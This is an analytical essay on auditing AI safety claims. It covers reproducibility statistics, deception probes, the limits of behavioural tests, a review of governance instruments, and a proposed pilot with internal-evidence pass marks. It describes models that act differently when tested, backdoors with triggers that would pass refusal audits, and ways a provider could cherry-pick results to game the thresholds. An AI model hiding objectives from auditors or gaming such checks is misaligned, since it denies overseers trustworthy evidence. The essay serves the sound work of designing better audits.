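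ISO 5725, a standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, distinguishes repeatability within a laboratory from reproducibility between laboratories. Let s_r be the standard deviation of repeated results in one laboratory, and s_L the standard deviation of the laboratories' long-run averages. A single result from a randomly chosen laboratory then has a standard deviation of

s_R = √(s_r² + s_L²)

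If errors follow a bell curve, the results of two laboratories will differ by less than about 2.8 × s_R in 95% of cases.

If a model has a long-run directional sharpness of 3, the 24% error estimated earlier for ten rounds gives an s_r of about 0.7. Two results could then differ by as much as 2, even with no variation between laboratories. Averaging over 25 seeds reduces s_r to 0.14 and the possible difference to 0.4. But if the laboratories use different software and s_L is 0.3, the possible difference is about 0.9 even with 25 seeds, and further averaging can't reduce it below about 0.8. Tan and colleagues' results don't include a comparison between laboratories, so the real value of s_L is unknown.

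If all laboratories used the same public random seed, their results would agree more closely and disputes would be easier to settle, but those results would all share the same sampling error.

Cooney and colleagues reimplemented the 2025 deception probe and uncovered the apparent error in its cut-off. Their work is the closest this field has come to a check by a second laboratory. Standards bodies have good reason to require an independent reimplementation before a standard takes effect, because it can uncover such errors.

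Behavioural tests often fall short of these requirements too. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The survey recommends validating measures of a model's internals before treating them as safety metrics.

Someone also has to be responsible for replacing audit inputs that have leaked, recalibrating the pass mark for new architectures, and withdrawing the test if developers learn to defeat it. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, which is slow when the models under test can change several times a year.

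### Whether behavioural tests can prove an absence

A regulator could avoid these problems by testing only a model's behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu argue that such tests are enough for many claims, but not for a claim that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. A model that hides an objective whenever it is tested produces the same outputs under test as a model without one, so behavioural tests can't distinguish them.

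They accept behavioural tests for bias, for robustness within stated limits, and for showing that a model has a particular capability. They call a safety claim "fragile", even though it may be true, if an independent party can't reproduce the check or the evidence doesn't support the conclusion.

The argument depends on the model being able to recognise a test. If it couldn't, an auditor could sample from ordinary use and calculate an upper limit on how often the model misbehaves, as in the calculations for deception probes. The concern has some experimental support, since Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which models from several developers distinguished tests from real deployment. But internal evidence has a similar weakness, because a probe can miss what a model hides.

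The main opposing view is that a safety case can combine several sources of evidence, none of which has to be conclusive alone. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and regulators of aircraft and medical devices already rely on similar arguments. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft and medical devices fail much better than how neural networks fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions in which these products operate.

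Another kind of safety case relies on the controls around the model, such as monitoring and limited permissions. It must show that these controls would keep harm within bounds even if the model were hostile. Seth and Sankarapu consider this compatible with their proposal, since controls limit the risk of a deployment while internal evidence concerns the model itself. They add that legal requirements are often about the model. However, a regulator concerned mainly with harm could ask about the deployment's risk instead, and a control argument can be tested by attacking the controls, without proving that the model has no hidden objective.

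For combining sources, Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability, behavioural robustness and governance disclosures separately, because a single score can hide a weakness in one of them, as the example of Anchors shows.

### A review of 21 governance instruments

Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, frameworks and voluntary codes to show how widespread the problem is. For each, they recorded what kind of access the accepted evidence requires and graded whether independent auditors can now verify the claims. Sixteen were amber, meaning partly verifiable. Singapore's AI Verify, a toolkit for testing specified properties, was part green and part amber. One had no grade, and three were red, although the paper's text gives the number of reds as four.

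The grades are the paper's own, and it checks only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text. The method also leaves room for judgement. Article 55 of the AI Act and California's SB-53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, have the same access code (behavioural tests plus documentation), but Article 55 is graded amber and SB-53 red. The difference seems to come from the paper's reading of how much developers are expected to show under each law, and readers could reasonably disagree with that reading.

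The access codes are more useful here than the grades. Only SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, assumes full white-box access. It would have required a third-party safety determination. Its successor, SB-53, relies on developers to publish transparency reports and to report critical incidents within 15 days, with no third-party audit before launch. Two other entries involve some access to internals. Access is partial under the AI Act's rules on oversight and conformity assessment, and voluntary under the UK's arrangements.

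The review doesn't record thresholds, so it doesn't rule out a law that sets a geometric pass mark. But a limit on a model's activations would be hard to enforce under regulatory instruments where the accepted evidence is mostly outputs and documents.

### A pilot with its own pass marks

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot that builds on the access developers already give outside evaluators. They consider interpretability too immature for legislators to require internal evidence yet. In the pilot, a provider would make a claim that an evaluator can check on secret examples, such as "the model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons", and support it with ordinary refusal rates and three kinds of internal evidence.

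| Evidence | What it should show | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | the activations indicate whether a prompt calls for refusal | AUC of 0.95 |
| Activation patching | disabling particular components lowers the refusal rate | effect of 1.5 standard deviations |
| Before/after comparison | the mechanism appeared during safety training | any positive difference |

In activation patching, a researcher replaces the activations at one point in the model with those from another input and observes how the output changes. Unlike a probe, this tests whether that part of the model contributes to the behaviour. An independent body sets the minimum values in advance. The evaluator then repeats each analysis on secure hardware, within a fixed computing budget, and publishes the result whether or not it matches the provider's.

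These minimum values are already pass marks for an internal audit, but Seth and Sankarapu don't calibrate them on faulty models. They base the first minimum on the AUCs reported for the 2025 deception probe. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUC of 0.95 catches only half of the relevant cases at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The second minimum depends on which distribution supplies the standard deviation. If it is the distribution of effects from disabling randomly chosen attention heads, and it follows a bell curve, about 6.7% of heads would be more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean by chance. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads has 5,120 heads, so a provider could choose from about 340 that pass. The third minimum is even weaker, because if training had no effect on the mechanism, measurement noise alone would give a positive difference about half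 the time.

Seth and Sankarapu hope that the three kinds of evidence together will be harder to game than any one alone. That may be true, but it depends on how often a faulty model meets all three minimums, and they report no tests of this.

The pilot also accepts only claims that an evaluator can settle with a set of examples, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests. This excludes the claims that motivate the pilot, such as the absence of a hidden objective. A model with a backdoor could refuse every dangerous request unless the prompt contained a trigger. Its refusal mechanism would be real, so it could meet all three minimums on prompts without the trigger.

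Model size also limits which tests auditors can run. Seth and Sankarapu think that current secure hardware can handle probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet full patching on models with more than 405 billion. To compare a model before and after safety training, auditors also need access to the earlier version, which developers may be reluctant to give.

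Seth and Sankarapu list results that would change their minds, including pilots in which internal evidence identified misaligned models no better than well-designed behavioural tests. A pilot that used only models submitted by their own developers couldn't test this, because nobody would know which models were faulty. Adding models with planted faults would let the pilot compare the two methods and measure the false-pass rates of the three minimums.
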